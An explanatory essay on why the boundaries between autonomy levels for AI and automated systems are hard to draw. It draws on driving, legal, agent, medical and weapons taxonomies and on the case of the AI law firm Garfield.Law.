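# Where one autonomy level ends and the next begins: the problem of classifying AI systems by level

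## What is an autonomy level, and what depends on the boundary between two levels?

An autonomy level is one of a set of numbered or named classes that sort systems by how much they do without a person. Scales of such levels exist for undersea vehicles, cars, medical robots, virtual assistants, legal software and AI agents. Most have between five and ten levels, from one where a person does everything to one where the machine does. The boundary between two adjacent levels is the criterion that puts a system in one rather than the other. Sellers, buyers and regulators act on a system's level, so they need to know where the boundaries are, but the people who write the scales have found them hard to state.

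### Four scales

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles from a distance, including the vehicles' sensors and mechanical arms, and how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. A ten-step scale descends from their work. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, it runs roughly like this:

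1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
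9. It acts, and informs the person only if it so decides.
10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Neighbouring steps can differ only slightly. At step 5 the system acts only if the person approves, while at step 6 it acts unless the person objects in time. Steps 7, 8 and 9 divide the work identically and differ only in what the system tells the person about it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman acknowledges the scale's wide influence but thinks it limits people's thinking. He also quotes Sheridan's rueful remark from 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected.

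The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is better known by its number, J3016. Its six levels are no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial driving automation (2), conditional driving automation (3), high driving automation (4) and full driving automation (5). They differ mainly in the role that the design leaves to a human. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) collects many criticisms of J3016 but still describes it as the prevalent taxonomy in its field.

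J3016 also includes the operational design domain, a concept that writers on other scales have borrowed. This is the set of conditions for which the makers designed a system, such as road type, weather, time of day or place. SAE International gives the examples of a driverless vehicle that operates only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and a truck that carries parts from a sea port along a prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Either vehicle could do all of its own driving and still be useless on an ordinary street at night. The concept allows one to call a system autonomous within its domain without calling it autonomous everywhere.

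Lance Eliot, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, applied the idea to law. In *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020), he proposed seven levels. He started with two classes (no automated legal reasoning, and some) and added another wherever a class seemed to combine unlike things.

| Level | Name | Eliot's examples or description | Status he gave in 2020 |
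|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Manual, paper-based work | In use |
| 1 | Simple assistance automation | Word processing, spreadsheets, online legal documents | Widely in use |
| 2 | Advanced assistance automation | Queries in natural language, machine learning for case prediction | Some in use |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous automation | Knowledge-based systems and machine learning for legal reasoning | Mainly prototypes and research |
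| 4 | Domain autonomous | Versed in one legal domain only | None as yet |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | Versatile across all legal domains | None as yet |
| 6 | Superhuman autonomous | Exceeds human legal reasoning | Indeterminate |

At Levels 1 and 2, the software assists a person who still does the task or makes the decision. Eliot regards both levels as ordinary automation. Their definitions differ only in the words "simple" and "advanced", so readers have to rely mostly on the examples to tell the levels apart.

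A semi-autonomous system, at level 3, does substantial parts of a task itself but still depends on a person for some of it. Eliot places it close to what people would call AI but short of autonomy. In his chart, a level 3 system has the role of assisting with legal work, as a word processor does, and the role changes to legal adviser only at level 4. He knew that some people would rather have no such level, because they think a system is either autonomous or not and that a vague middle category invites misuse. He kept it because some systems do fall in between and have to be classified somewhere.

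A Level 4 system, called domain-autonomous, does the whole task without a person, but only within a limited domain. Eliot adapts the operational design domain, replacing roads and weather with areas of law. A domain might be an area such as bankruptcy, family or tax law, or a kind of work such as contracts or legal research. Eliot does not choose between these two ways of dividing the field or fix how large a domain must be. He concedes that someone could pick smaller and smaller subdomains until it became nearly trivial to claim autonomy within one.

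Eliot's remark that no level 4 system existed dates from 2020, so it is not evidence about legal software at the end of 2026. He expected the status column to change while the definitions stayed the same.

The most recent of the four scales concerns AI agents, which are programs that use one or more AI models to act in an environment, for instance by browsing the web or running code. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the term still has no standard definition. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role. To show how the levels differ, they imagine one agent, with the same model and tools at every level, receiving the same request for help in understanding the economic impact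 of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans and runs the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** User and agent share the work. The user edits the plan directly, hands over the reading, keeps the data analysis, and can take over any of the agent's tasks at any time.
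- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent plans and leads. The user can comment, pause it and request changes, but cannot take control.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past, such as a login screen, or needs a signature on a consequential action.
- **Observer (level 5).** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

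The agent's abilities are the same in every version, so Feng and his co-authors conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent ranks low on their scale if it has to consult its user before every action. Eliot's examples are kinds of technology, and a product moves up his scale as its technology improves. The same number can therefore mean different things on the two scales. A level 4 car needs nobody to take over within its domain, while a level 4 agent may stop and wait for a password.

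### What turns on a boundary

The boundary between two levels affects what a vendor may claim. Eliot wrote his framework partly because legal technology companies were making claims that nobody could check. *Shedding Light on Artificial Intelligence in the Law* gives the example of two competing tools for e-discovery, the search through electronic documents for evidence in a lawsuit. If one tool is rated level 2 and the other level 3, a buyer will take the level 3 product to be more autonomous. The higher rating is then worth money, so the seller of the level 2 tool has a reason to argue about where level 3 begins.

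Carmakers face the same temptation. Kim and colleagues argue that ambiguity in the middle of the driving scale lets marketing exaggerate what level 1 and level 2 systems can do. They cite a survey finding that 92 per cent of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car, when no car with a level 3 system had reached the European market. The survey does not show that the levels, or any advertisement based on them, caused this belief.

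This confusion matters because the level also determines how much supervision a system needs. Under SAE International's definitions, the driver of a level 1 or 2 car has to monitor the system, respond when it does something inappropriate and do the rest of the driving. If adaptive cruise control fails to keep its distance from the car ahead in a bend, the driver is supposed to notice and brake. From level 3 upwards, the system monitors its own performance. Someone who mistakes a level 2 car for a level 3 car may therefore stop monitoring it, even though its safety depends on them doing so. This mistake is becoming easier to make. Kim and colleagues point to newer level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel and may start lane changes themselves. Users of AI agents have similar trouble. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study in which some participants misunderstood when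 they needed to take over.

Liability is tied to supervision, since one of the first questions after an accident is who was supposed to be watching. The first purpose SAE International lists for its levels is to clarify the human driver's role, and the second is to settle the scope of laws and regulations. Someone who ignores the road while a level 1 system is running is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. The level does not decide a lawsuit by itself, however. J3016 warns that words such as "driver" and "operator" may have legal meanings that differ from its technical ones.

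A high rating helps a vendor sell its product, but it exposes the vendor to a separate risk, because someone can later prove the rating false. Eliot imagines a company that rates its legal AI at level 4 and later faces evidence that the product never qualified. He reports that some vendors might prefer to avoid the scale altogether for that reason.

Finally, a product's level may determine whether it needs permission. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that sets the maximum level at which an agent may operate in a given environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent, along with evidence that it behaves at a certain level and no higher. That body would run its own tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again.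 If this proposal were adopted, a developer whose agent fell just above a boundary could not deploy it as certified. Eliot considers that legislators might write his own levels into law, and worries that doing so before anyone knows what the technology is good for could stifle it.

The legal or commercial importance of a boundary between levels may not match its practical importance. Feng and his co-authors describe a level 5 agent that can earn revenue on its own and a level 4 agent that fails at the same task because it lacks one approval from its user. The two agents pose similar risks if the user can give that approval with a single click, but a safety framework that tests only whether an agent succeeds alone would treat the level 5 agent as more dangerous.

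### The problem as Eliot states it

The boundary between levels is unclear even at the bottom of Eliot's scale. A fax machine strictly does automate something, which would put an office task that relies on one at level 1, but some people think it hardly counts as automation and would put the task at level 0. Nobody gains much from a level 1 label, and Eliot is content to allow some leeway because he doubts that many people will care.

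People do care about the boundary between levels 1 and 2. Vendors would rather have the higher rating, and Eliot expects "great debate and consternation" over which products deserve it. He rules out fractional ratings such as 2.5, as he says most frameworks do, including J3016, so a product close to the boundary must be placed on one side or the other. He would like an "ironclad" set of metrics or stipulations to exclude products with no reasonable claim to level 2, but he does not have one. The same difficulty arises between levels 2 and 3, and he thinks it is general, writing that levels of autonomy "tend to defy any simple indication of metrics or enumeration" that would put the boundary beyond dispute.

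He doesn't prove the general claim, and one author's trouble with one draft scale would be weak evidence for it. Many more people have put far more work into the driving standard, and its history also supports the claim. SAE International first issued J3016 in 2014 and published a revision with the International Organization for Standardization in 2021. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the main change was new language to clarify the distinction between level 3 and level 4.

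Eliot mentions several possible ways to separate the levels. Someone could list every kind of legal technology at each level, so that a product could be rated by finding it on the list. Researchers could look for a mathematical formula that separates the levels. A standards body could define each level in detail, judge the products that vendors submit and certify the level they have reached. For now, he relies on a reasonableness test, which means asking whether a rating fits the overall spirit and intent of the levels. He calls the matter an open research question and does not assume that it has a final answer.

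## Why is it hard to say exactly where one level ends?

Eliot's difficulty has at least six causes. They often occur together, so two people arguing about a product's level may be arguing about different things without noticing. Separating the causes helps because fixing one can leave the others in place. For example, a committee could set exactly how many human approvals a level allows and still have to decide whether to count them for one feature or for the whole product.

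### Differences of degree

Suppose an AI agent performs 100 actions during a job and must ask a person to approve each one. The agent is assistive, because the person decides everything. If the agent may then take one of those actions without asking, 99 approvals remain, and few people would say that this change alone had moved it up a level. Few would say so at 98 or 97 either, and approvals can be removed one at a time until the agent asks for none.

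This is a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. (One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one.) In full, it runs:

1. An agent that needs approval for 100 of its 100 actions is assistive.
2. For any number *n* from 1 to 100, if an agent that needs approval for *n* actions is assistive, then so is an agent that needs approval for *n* − 1.
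3. Therefore, an agent that needs approval for none of its actions is assistive.

Applying premise 2 a hundred times leads to the conclusion, which is false. The reasoning also works in reverse. An agent that needs no approvals is not assistive, and adding one approval hardly seems enough to make it assistive. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that an agent needing approval for everything is not assistive. The small-step premise must therefore be wrong, but it is hard to identify the step at which it fails.

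Philosophers have several explanations. Timothy Williamson argues that a vague word has an exact cut-off, though nobody can know where it is. Kit Fine argues that a vague word has many acceptable precise versions, each with its own cut-off. On his view, it is true that a cut-off exists, but not true of any particular number that it is the cut-off. Others hold that "this agent is assistive" becomes slightly less true at every step. A standards body could not get a number from any of these theories. It can still choose one, as legislators do for the voting age, if it accepts that agents with 50 and 49 approvals will be assigned different levels while doing almost the same thing.

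The boundary between semi-autonomous and domain-autonomous is also hard to fix, even though domain-autonomous seems to mean zero approvals. A strict zero puts an agent that stops once for a password in the same class as an agent that stops 40 times for advice. Anyone who thinks this is unfair and decides to ignore negligible approvals has to say how many are negligible, which raises the same problem again, this time counting up from zero.

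### Several dimensions at once

Counting approvals also treats them all as equal. An agent that asks only before it spends money may leave its user more control than one that asks before each of 50 web searches.

In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) separated three dimensions along which automation can increase. He was writing for the US Air Force's research laboratory, mostly about drones, but his example was a subordinate arranging a business trip. A subordinate who can act on "Get me to LAX on Monday" works at a higher level of abstraction than one who needs to be told which website to use and whether to book a car. A subordinate who hands over a complete itinerary with tickets has more authority than one who submits each decision for approval. A subordinate who can spend $5,000 of the company's credit controls more resources than one who has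 to ask about anything over $100.

Miller divides authority into seven grades. With full authority, the system just does the task. In the next five grades, in descending order, it must report what it did, must let the supervisor override it, must wait for approval, may only recommend a plan, or may only comment on the supervisor's plan. In the lowest grade, it has no authority. One job can mix several grades. A drone might need approval to take off, have full authority over its route, and only recommend how to photograph the target. In Miller's view, the steps on Sheridan's ten-step scale differ mostly in authority, and the scale gives little information about which tasks the machine is doing.

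Miller's rule is that the level of automation rises when any of the dimensions rises. This can rank two systems if one is at least as high as the other on every dimension, but not if each is higher on a different dimension. For example, travel assistant A might plan a whole trip from one vague request but need approval for every booking, while assistant B might buy exactly the ticket it is told to buy, without asking. Each could get a score from 1 to 3 on abstraction, authority and resources, though only as an illustration, because Miller assigns no scores or weights.

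| | Scores | Equal weights | Weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | (3, 1, 2) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Assistant B | (1, 3, 2) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Neither assistant scores higher on every dimension, and their totals are equal when the dimensions have equal weights. A's total minus B's is twice the difference between the weight on abstraction and the weight on authority, so weighting one dimension even slightly more decides which assistant ranks higher. If a boundary between levels were at 2.0, that slight difference in weight would also put the two assistants on opposite sides of it. Adding the scores also assumes that a step up in abstraction is worth as much as a step up in authority, and nothing in the scores justifies that.

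In the 1960s, the philosopher William Alston distinguished two kinds of vagueness that fit these two problems well. Some words are vague in degree. Nobody can say, for example, how many inhabitants a town needs to become a city. Other words are vague about which combination of conditions is enough. Religions typically involve belief in supernatural beings, sacred objects, rituals, a moral code and several other things. Something with all of these features is a religion, but it is unclear which of them it could lack and still be one. "Autonomous" is vague in both ways. Fixing an exact number of approvals would address the vagueness of degree, but it would still be unclear whether a system that needs few approvals and can only follow detailed orders is autonomous.

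### What the level is a level of

People also disagree about levels because they are rating different things. A car may have one feature that keeps it in its lane while the driver watches and another that parks it with nobody inside. The two features have different levels, and neither is obviously the level of the whole car.

Eliot discusses a law office that does some tasks on paper and others with software. Someone might rate the office at level 0 because part of its work uses no automation, or at level 1 because part of it does. He rejects both ratings and says that each task should have its own. But he also objects to rating a task at level 0 when an office does it by hand although software for it exists. He would rather use the levels to describe the general state of the technology than the habits of one office. He has therefore switched from rating a task in a particular office to rating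 a kind of task across the whole profession, and neither is a rating of a product, which is what a vendor wants.

Rating each task separately is sensible, but it doesn't give a single level for the whole system to those who need one. A product might have nine functions that wait for approval and one that runs alone. The vendor would probably advertise the highest level, and a cautious regulator might also use it because it reflects the most independent thing the product can do. A buyer who wants to know how much staff time the product saves would care more about the other nine functions.

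### How small a domain can be

Eliot leaves the size of a domain open. He lists 21 areas of law and 14 kinds of legal work as possible domains. Crossing the two lists gives 294 combinations, and he asks whether one of them, case management for real estate law, would be a domain or a subdomain. Domains could be narrower still. A program that only does date arithmetic could work out, from the date of an unpaid invoice, the last day on which the creditor can sue. If deadlines for unpaid invoices counted as a domain, this program would be domain-autonomous because it does the whole task without a person.

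Eliot replies that the driving standard doesn't fix the size of its domains either, and people use its level 4 anyway. This is a fair point as long as the domain is stated with the level. A buyer who knows that a truck drives itself only between one port and one warehouse has no reason to feel misled, but a buyer who hears only "level 4" learns very little. Even when the domain is stated, someone still has to decide when it is too small for the system to qualify for the level, which is another question of degree.

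### What counts as ordinary automation

Eliot expects people's idea of ordinary automation to change over time, and he accepts that the levels may then need adjusting. For example, within six years, publications disagreed about whether one law firm's software was AI. In February 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised a firm called LawFairy. Its software encodes immigration law as a structured set of decisions, and the same answers always lead to the same result. Legal Futures ran the headline *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, while Global Legal Post ran *SRA authorises new AI-powered law firm LawFairy*. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, wrote that the firm delivers its services entirely through AI.

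Some of this may be careless wording. But Eliot's examples put knowledge-based systems, which reason from encoded facts and rules, a level above machine learning for predicting cases. Someone who thinks of AI as language models might now reverse that order. One rater could then put LawFairy's software at level 2 and another at level 3, even if both understood exactly how it works.

This problem affects scales that define levels by technology the most. The scale by Feng and his co-authors uses user roles, which are more stable. Still, people tend to stop counting something as part of a task once machines always do it. For example, typists once had to decide when to start a new line, but nobody now thinks of a word processor as acting without approval when it starts one.

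### Able, allowed and used

A system's ability, its permissions and its actual use can each suggest a different level. In one of Miller's military examples, the rules of engagement require a human to approve every weapons release, so the automation can at most act with that approval, however capable it is. In another, an aircraft's operator has no way to inspect individual flight-control commands, so the automation must have nearly full authority over them, whether or not anyone would have chosen to trust it that far.

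The way people use a system can drift away from both its ability and the policy that governs it. For example, an email agent might be able to answer all of a company's routine messages, but the company requires an employee to approve each reply. After a few weeks, the employee clicks "approve" without reading. The agent is domain-autonomous for routine mail if classified by ability, and assistive if classified by policy, since a person is supposed to decide on every message. In practice, nobody is deciding. A regulator who wants to know what would happen if the company dropped the approval step would look at the agent's ability, while someone investigating a disastrous reply would look at how the employee had been approving replies.

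### Vagueness and missing facts

Some disagreements about a level come from missing facts rather than vagueness. Suppose a vendor sells a contract-review service and won't say whether its staff finish the difficult contracts. Customers can't tell whether the service is domain-autonomous, but an audit would settle the matter. In a borderline case, people who agree on the facts can still choose different levels. More investigation won't settle their disagreement, although it may show that a supposed borderline case is really a clear one. Even if Williamson is right that an exact cut-off exists, no audit of the product would find it.

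Some products clearly belong to one level, even though others are borderline. A word processor is assistive, and a truck that drives a fixed route with nobody on board or on call is domain-autonomous on that route. The sorites argument gives no reason to doubt either classification. The driving standard claims that its levels never overlap, but a scale can be useful even if they do, as long as it sorts most products correctly and its users know which ones are doubtful. With autonomy levels, doubtful products may be common, because a seller gains from building something just good enough to claim the higher level.

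Adding a middle level, such as Eliot's semi-autonomous level, gives the doubtful area a name but does not remove the doubt, because it replaces one boundary with two.

### Garfield, a law firm near the boundary

All six causes affect Garfield.Law, which the SRA announced in May 2025 as the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised to provide regulated legal services. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes the process. The user uploads an invoice and any contract. The software checks whether the claim is still in time, looks up the debtor's finances in the company register, and offers to send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter for £7.50. If the debtor doesn't pay, it can draft and issue a claim, apply for judgment if there is no response, and otherwise prepare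 the documents for a trial.

Both the client and a solicitor oversee what Garfield does. The SRA said that Garfield "is not autonomous" and takes a step only when the client has approved it, which the Law Gazette reports was a condition of authorisation. At the launch, Philip Young, the litigator who co-founded the firm, was checking every document and planned to move to a risk-based sample once he was confident in the results. He described a stricter arrangement after the *Mazur* ruling of 2025, which held that people without authorisation may only support an authorised person in conducting litigation. In Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, he says that a qualified solicitor checks each document before it goes out. He was doing this himself, and said he would recruit more solicitors if there were too many documents for him. Automated checks would be used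 in addition to the human ones. The named solicitors remain responsible to the regulator for everything the system produces.

In June 2026 Garfield won its first trial, for a freelance consultant whose client owed her £7,000. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, reported that no lawyer had overseen the work before the trial. That conflicts with Young's account of how the firm operates. Either the report is mistaken or the firm had changed its practice, and the firm's records would show which. The uncertainty here comes from a missing fact rather than from vagueness. But even if the records showed that Young had read every page, Garfield's level would still be open to argument.

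Young's original plan to check only a sample of the documents is a practical case of the sorites argument. If he read 99 of every 100, hardly anyone would classify Garfield a level higher, and if he then read fewer and fewer, there would be no obvious point at which to do so.

On Miller's dimensions, Garfield resembles travel assistant A. The client gives it an abstract task, roughly "get my money back", and it works out the steps. Its authority is low because it has to submit each step for approval. Someone who cares mainly about planning will rate its autonomy higher than someone who cares mainly about permission.

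A system's level also depends on how much of it is being classified. Garfield looks up corporate debtors in the company register automatically, but its letters and court documents need approval. The firm as a whole had a team of about 15 people at its launch, including four solicitors and a barrister, so it would not count as autonomous software.

The system's domain could be the recovery of small debts, or only the paperwork before a trial. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that in the June case the software produced the particulars of claim, answered a counterclaim, wrote four witness statements and prepared the trial bundle. A human barrister then argued the case, which means the system did not do the whole task if the domain includes the hearing. The barrister is irrelevant if the domain covers only the paperwork. This smaller domain is not artificial,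 since Young says that 70 to 80 per cent of formal letters lead to payment or some other resolution without litigation.

The product combines fixed rules with language models. In the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, an interview from August 2025, Young explains that the rules are in charge and limit what the language models can do. Both parts match Eliot's examples of level 3. A rater who now regards fixed rules as ordinary software might count only the language models as AI, and give the product a lower level because fewer AI components are in control.

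Finally, the regulator's "not autonomous" describes what Garfield is allowed to do, and is weak evidence of what it could do. Some evidence of its ability comes from a television test in which Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared a claim for a builder who was owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and Garfield took less than ten minutes. A senior lawyer who did not know which was which preferred the trainee's documents because they contained more information, though she called Garfield's "a good attempt". One claim cannot establish how often the solicitor's check is necessary. Computer Weekly describes the process in practice as having "virtually no human involvement" and also says that claimants authorise each step, which is consistent if authorising a step takes one click.

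One reason to call Garfield semi-autonomous is that a solicitor reads every document and can stop it, so the firm's legal work still depends on a person. Another is that the software does only part of a lawyer's job. The SRA says that it cannot propose case law, and Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that it won't advise on the merits of a case. When the Law Gazette questioned its chatbot, it replied that it could not act as a lawyer or give legal advice. These limits fit the assisting role that Eliot gives to level 3.

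The argument for calling Garfield domain-autonomous is that, within small debt claims that end before a hearing, it drafts everything and chooses which options to offer. The client approves each draft, but Young compares this to his former law firm, which also sent every draft to the client for approval because the client supplies the facts and the lawyer decides how to present them. Nobody concludes that the firm did only part of the legal work, or that junior lawyers didn't write their drafts because someone checked them.

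The comparison works for the client's approval, because no human law firm would be autonomous if a client's consent counted against autonomy. It is less convincing for the solicitor's check, because a junior lawyer whose every letter needs a partner's approval is not working independently. So "semi-autonomous" better describes the service as Young says he runs it. If he stopped reading the documents and the results stayed as good, it would be hard to deny that Garfield was domain-autonomous for claims that settle early. Someone who sees his reading as quality control on finished work could already call Garfield domain-autonomous without getting any fact wrong.

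## Can the boundary be drawn by listing what each level covers?

Eliot raises the idea of listing what each level covers, which looks like the easiest way to settle arguments like the one over Garfield because a vendor or regulator would only have to look a product up. He doubts that a list would work but doesn't explain what would go wrong. The problems depend largely on whether the list contains products, techniques or functions.

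### Products, techniques and functions

A list of products is the quickest to use. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for developing and using weapons that perform some functions on their own. It does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire. People could easily disagree about whether a mine is autonomous, since it explodes under whoever steps on it and no operator chooses the victim. Excluding mines by name avoids that argument. The list works because it only has to exclude a few familiar things. Eliot's list would have to place every legal product on the market, and someone would have to add each new one.

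Techniques are more general than products, and most of Eliot's examples above level 1 are techniques, such as natural-language queries at level 2 and knowledge-based systems at level 3. These examples don't fit well with the rest of his paper, where he declines to discuss AI techniques because they change so quickly. He also quotes with approval the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, who wrote that autonomy "should be associated with functionality and not with specific techniques".

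Machine learning appears at both levels, so it cannot distinguish them. The levels differ in purpose, which is predicting a case at level 2 and legal reasoning at level 3. Even that difference is unclear, since a program that predicts a ruling by comparing the case with similar precedents arguably does both.

Technique lists also go out of date quickly. In 2020, a natural-language query in legal software usually meant a search that returned documents. A lawyer can now type a question into a language model and get a draft argument. This is still a natural-language query, which Eliot lists at level 2, but the software may do far more of the work than a knowledge-based system at level 3.

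A list of functions avoids this by describing what a system does, however it does it. The driving standard takes this approach when it divides driving into subtasks such as steering and controlling speed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered a more general list in the same 2000 paper that contains the ten-step scale. They divided work into four stages:

1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
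3. deciding what to do
4. carrying out the decision

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Garfield, for example, does the first two stages by itself, gives the client options to choose from in stage 3, and needs approval to complete stage 4. This description is clearer than "semi-autonomous", but anyone who wants a single level still has to combine the four ratings.

The boundary could be drawn at a single stage, but the stages overlap. Suppose a system counts as assistive until it takes over stage 3, on the grounds that a person who makes the decision is still in charge. Under this rule, a search tool that shows a lawyer ten cases out of 4,000 is only supplying information, yet it has also determined which 3,990 she will probably never read.

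### Medical software: detecting, analysing and interpreting

American insurers use a set of codes called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) to track and pay for medical services. The codes describe doctors' work, so they had no standard words for the share done by software. In *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022) explain how a working group of the American Medical Association chose three terms: assistive, augmentative and autonomous. The classification took effect in January 2022 as Appendix S of the code set.

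Appendix S is a list of functions that deliberately excludes techniques. It leaves "AI" undefined because the term isn't needed to describe any medical product's clinical use. An expert system, which applies rules taken from human experts, can fall into the same category as a product of machine learning. The version in the American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025) separated the categories as follows.

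| | Assistive | Augmentative | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main function | Detects relevant data | Analyses or quantifies data | Interprets data and reaches conclusions |
| Does it analyse data? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it make an independent diagnosis or management decision? | No | No | Yes |
| Must a doctor or other qualified professional interpret and report? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Example | Assessing the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram | Estimating how far a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart | Examining images of the retina |

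The assistive example is odd because assistive software supposedly does no analysis, yet inferring a risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, seems to require it. According to the American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, four years of feedback also showed that applicants and reviewers needed clearer boundaries, particularly between assistive and augmentative.

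The panel that maintains the codes therefore revised the definitions in May 2026. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S* now classifies software by its output and the role of that output in care, whereas the old version referred to the work of the machine. Software is assistive if it provides relevant data without deriving a parameter, which is a number or category such as an index, score or classification. It is augmentative if it derives a parameter that differs in kind from the input and requires more than adding, averaging or measuring. It is autonomous if it also independently produces a clinically meaningful interpretation.

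This is an improvement because a reviewer can look for a score in the output without first deciding what counts as analysis. The panel also made "clinically meaningful" easier to check by requiring documentation that the output contributes to managing patients. Frank and his co-authors had left it to the judgement of a prudent physician.

But the boundary between assistive and augmentative is still unclear in places. The new text allows assistive software to use the phrase "risk for" in its output, but lists "risk scores" as augmentative. Suppose a program calculates from an electrocardiogram that a patient has an 83 per cent chance of heart dysfunction. If it displays that figure, it has produced a risk score. If it displays only "at risk for heart dysfunction" whenever the figure passes 50 per cent, its developer can argue that it is assistive. A reviewer who agrees completely with the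 developer about how the software works could still reply that sorting patients into "at risk" and "not at risk" is a classification, which makes the program augmentative.

The association divides its top category, autonomous software, into three levels. At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor must accept or reject it. At Level II the doctor gets a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. At Level III the software starts the action itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes. Software at all three levels interprets data, so the association had to separate the levels by how much authority the software has, much as Sheridan's scale does. Level I software would count as assistive on many other scales, because a doctor still makes the decision.

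Only one AI-classified code existed when the panel first considered the classification in 2021. The panel has since accepted 43, in fields such as cardiology, cancer care and insulin dosing, and later applicants can use these codes as examples to compare their products with. Applicants and the panel evidently find the categories usable, but the number of codes is not evidence that different reviewers would apply the categories in the same way.

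### Weapons: who selects the target

Directive 3000.09 separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons almost entirely by whether an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", while a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The 2012 edition said "human operator" in the first definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the current edition drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the boundary is unchanged.

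A weapon's classification determines what approval it needs. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. The directive has never banned autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 edition neither prohibited them nor required a "human in the loop".

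The boundary then depends on what it means to select a target. A pilot who locks a missile onto a particular aircraft and fires has clearly selected it. Homing missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify. The operator fires the missile towards where the target should be, and its sensor finds something to hit when it arrives. The Pentagon gives these missiles as an example of semi-autonomous weapons.

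Suppose an operator aims a missile at one enemy ship, but three similar ships are in the area when it arrives. One could say that the operator selected the target before launch and the missile only had to find it, or that the missile selected the target, because no person chose that ship over the other two. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, objected in 2015 that the semi-autonomous category includes missiles that make the final choice themselves. The Pentagon classed one of the disputed weapons, an American long-range anti-ship missile that can recognise ships during its flight, as semi-autonomous because people choose its target before launch.

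The directive's reference to "specific target groups" supports the Pentagon's view, since an operator could select all three ships as a group. But someone has to decide how specific a group must be. The three ships in one convoy are a specific group, and all enemy warships in a strait might be, but "anything within 100 miles that looks like a warship" hardly is. An operator could choose many descriptions in between, so the sorites problem recurs within the meaning of a function. The dispute continues, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, though the title calls only for an update.

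The directive deals better with weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Such a weapon loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, so its maker cannot avoid review by pointing to the mode in which an operator picks every target.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt for other reasons. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself does not need the senior review if an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. The department still classifies the gun as autonomous, but exempts it because of what it shoots at and why. When a function list is used this way, the department doesn't have to rely on a single boundary to decide which weapons need review.

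### Airlines that gave up their levels

Airlines have tried defining levels of automation by listing functions, and their crews used those levels every day. For *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, a working group from regulators and industry interviewed airlines about their automation policies. Several had started with rigid definitions of levels, arranged in a simple hierarchy. After using them in training and in flight, several concluded that the hierarchy did not exist and changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination of features suited the situation.

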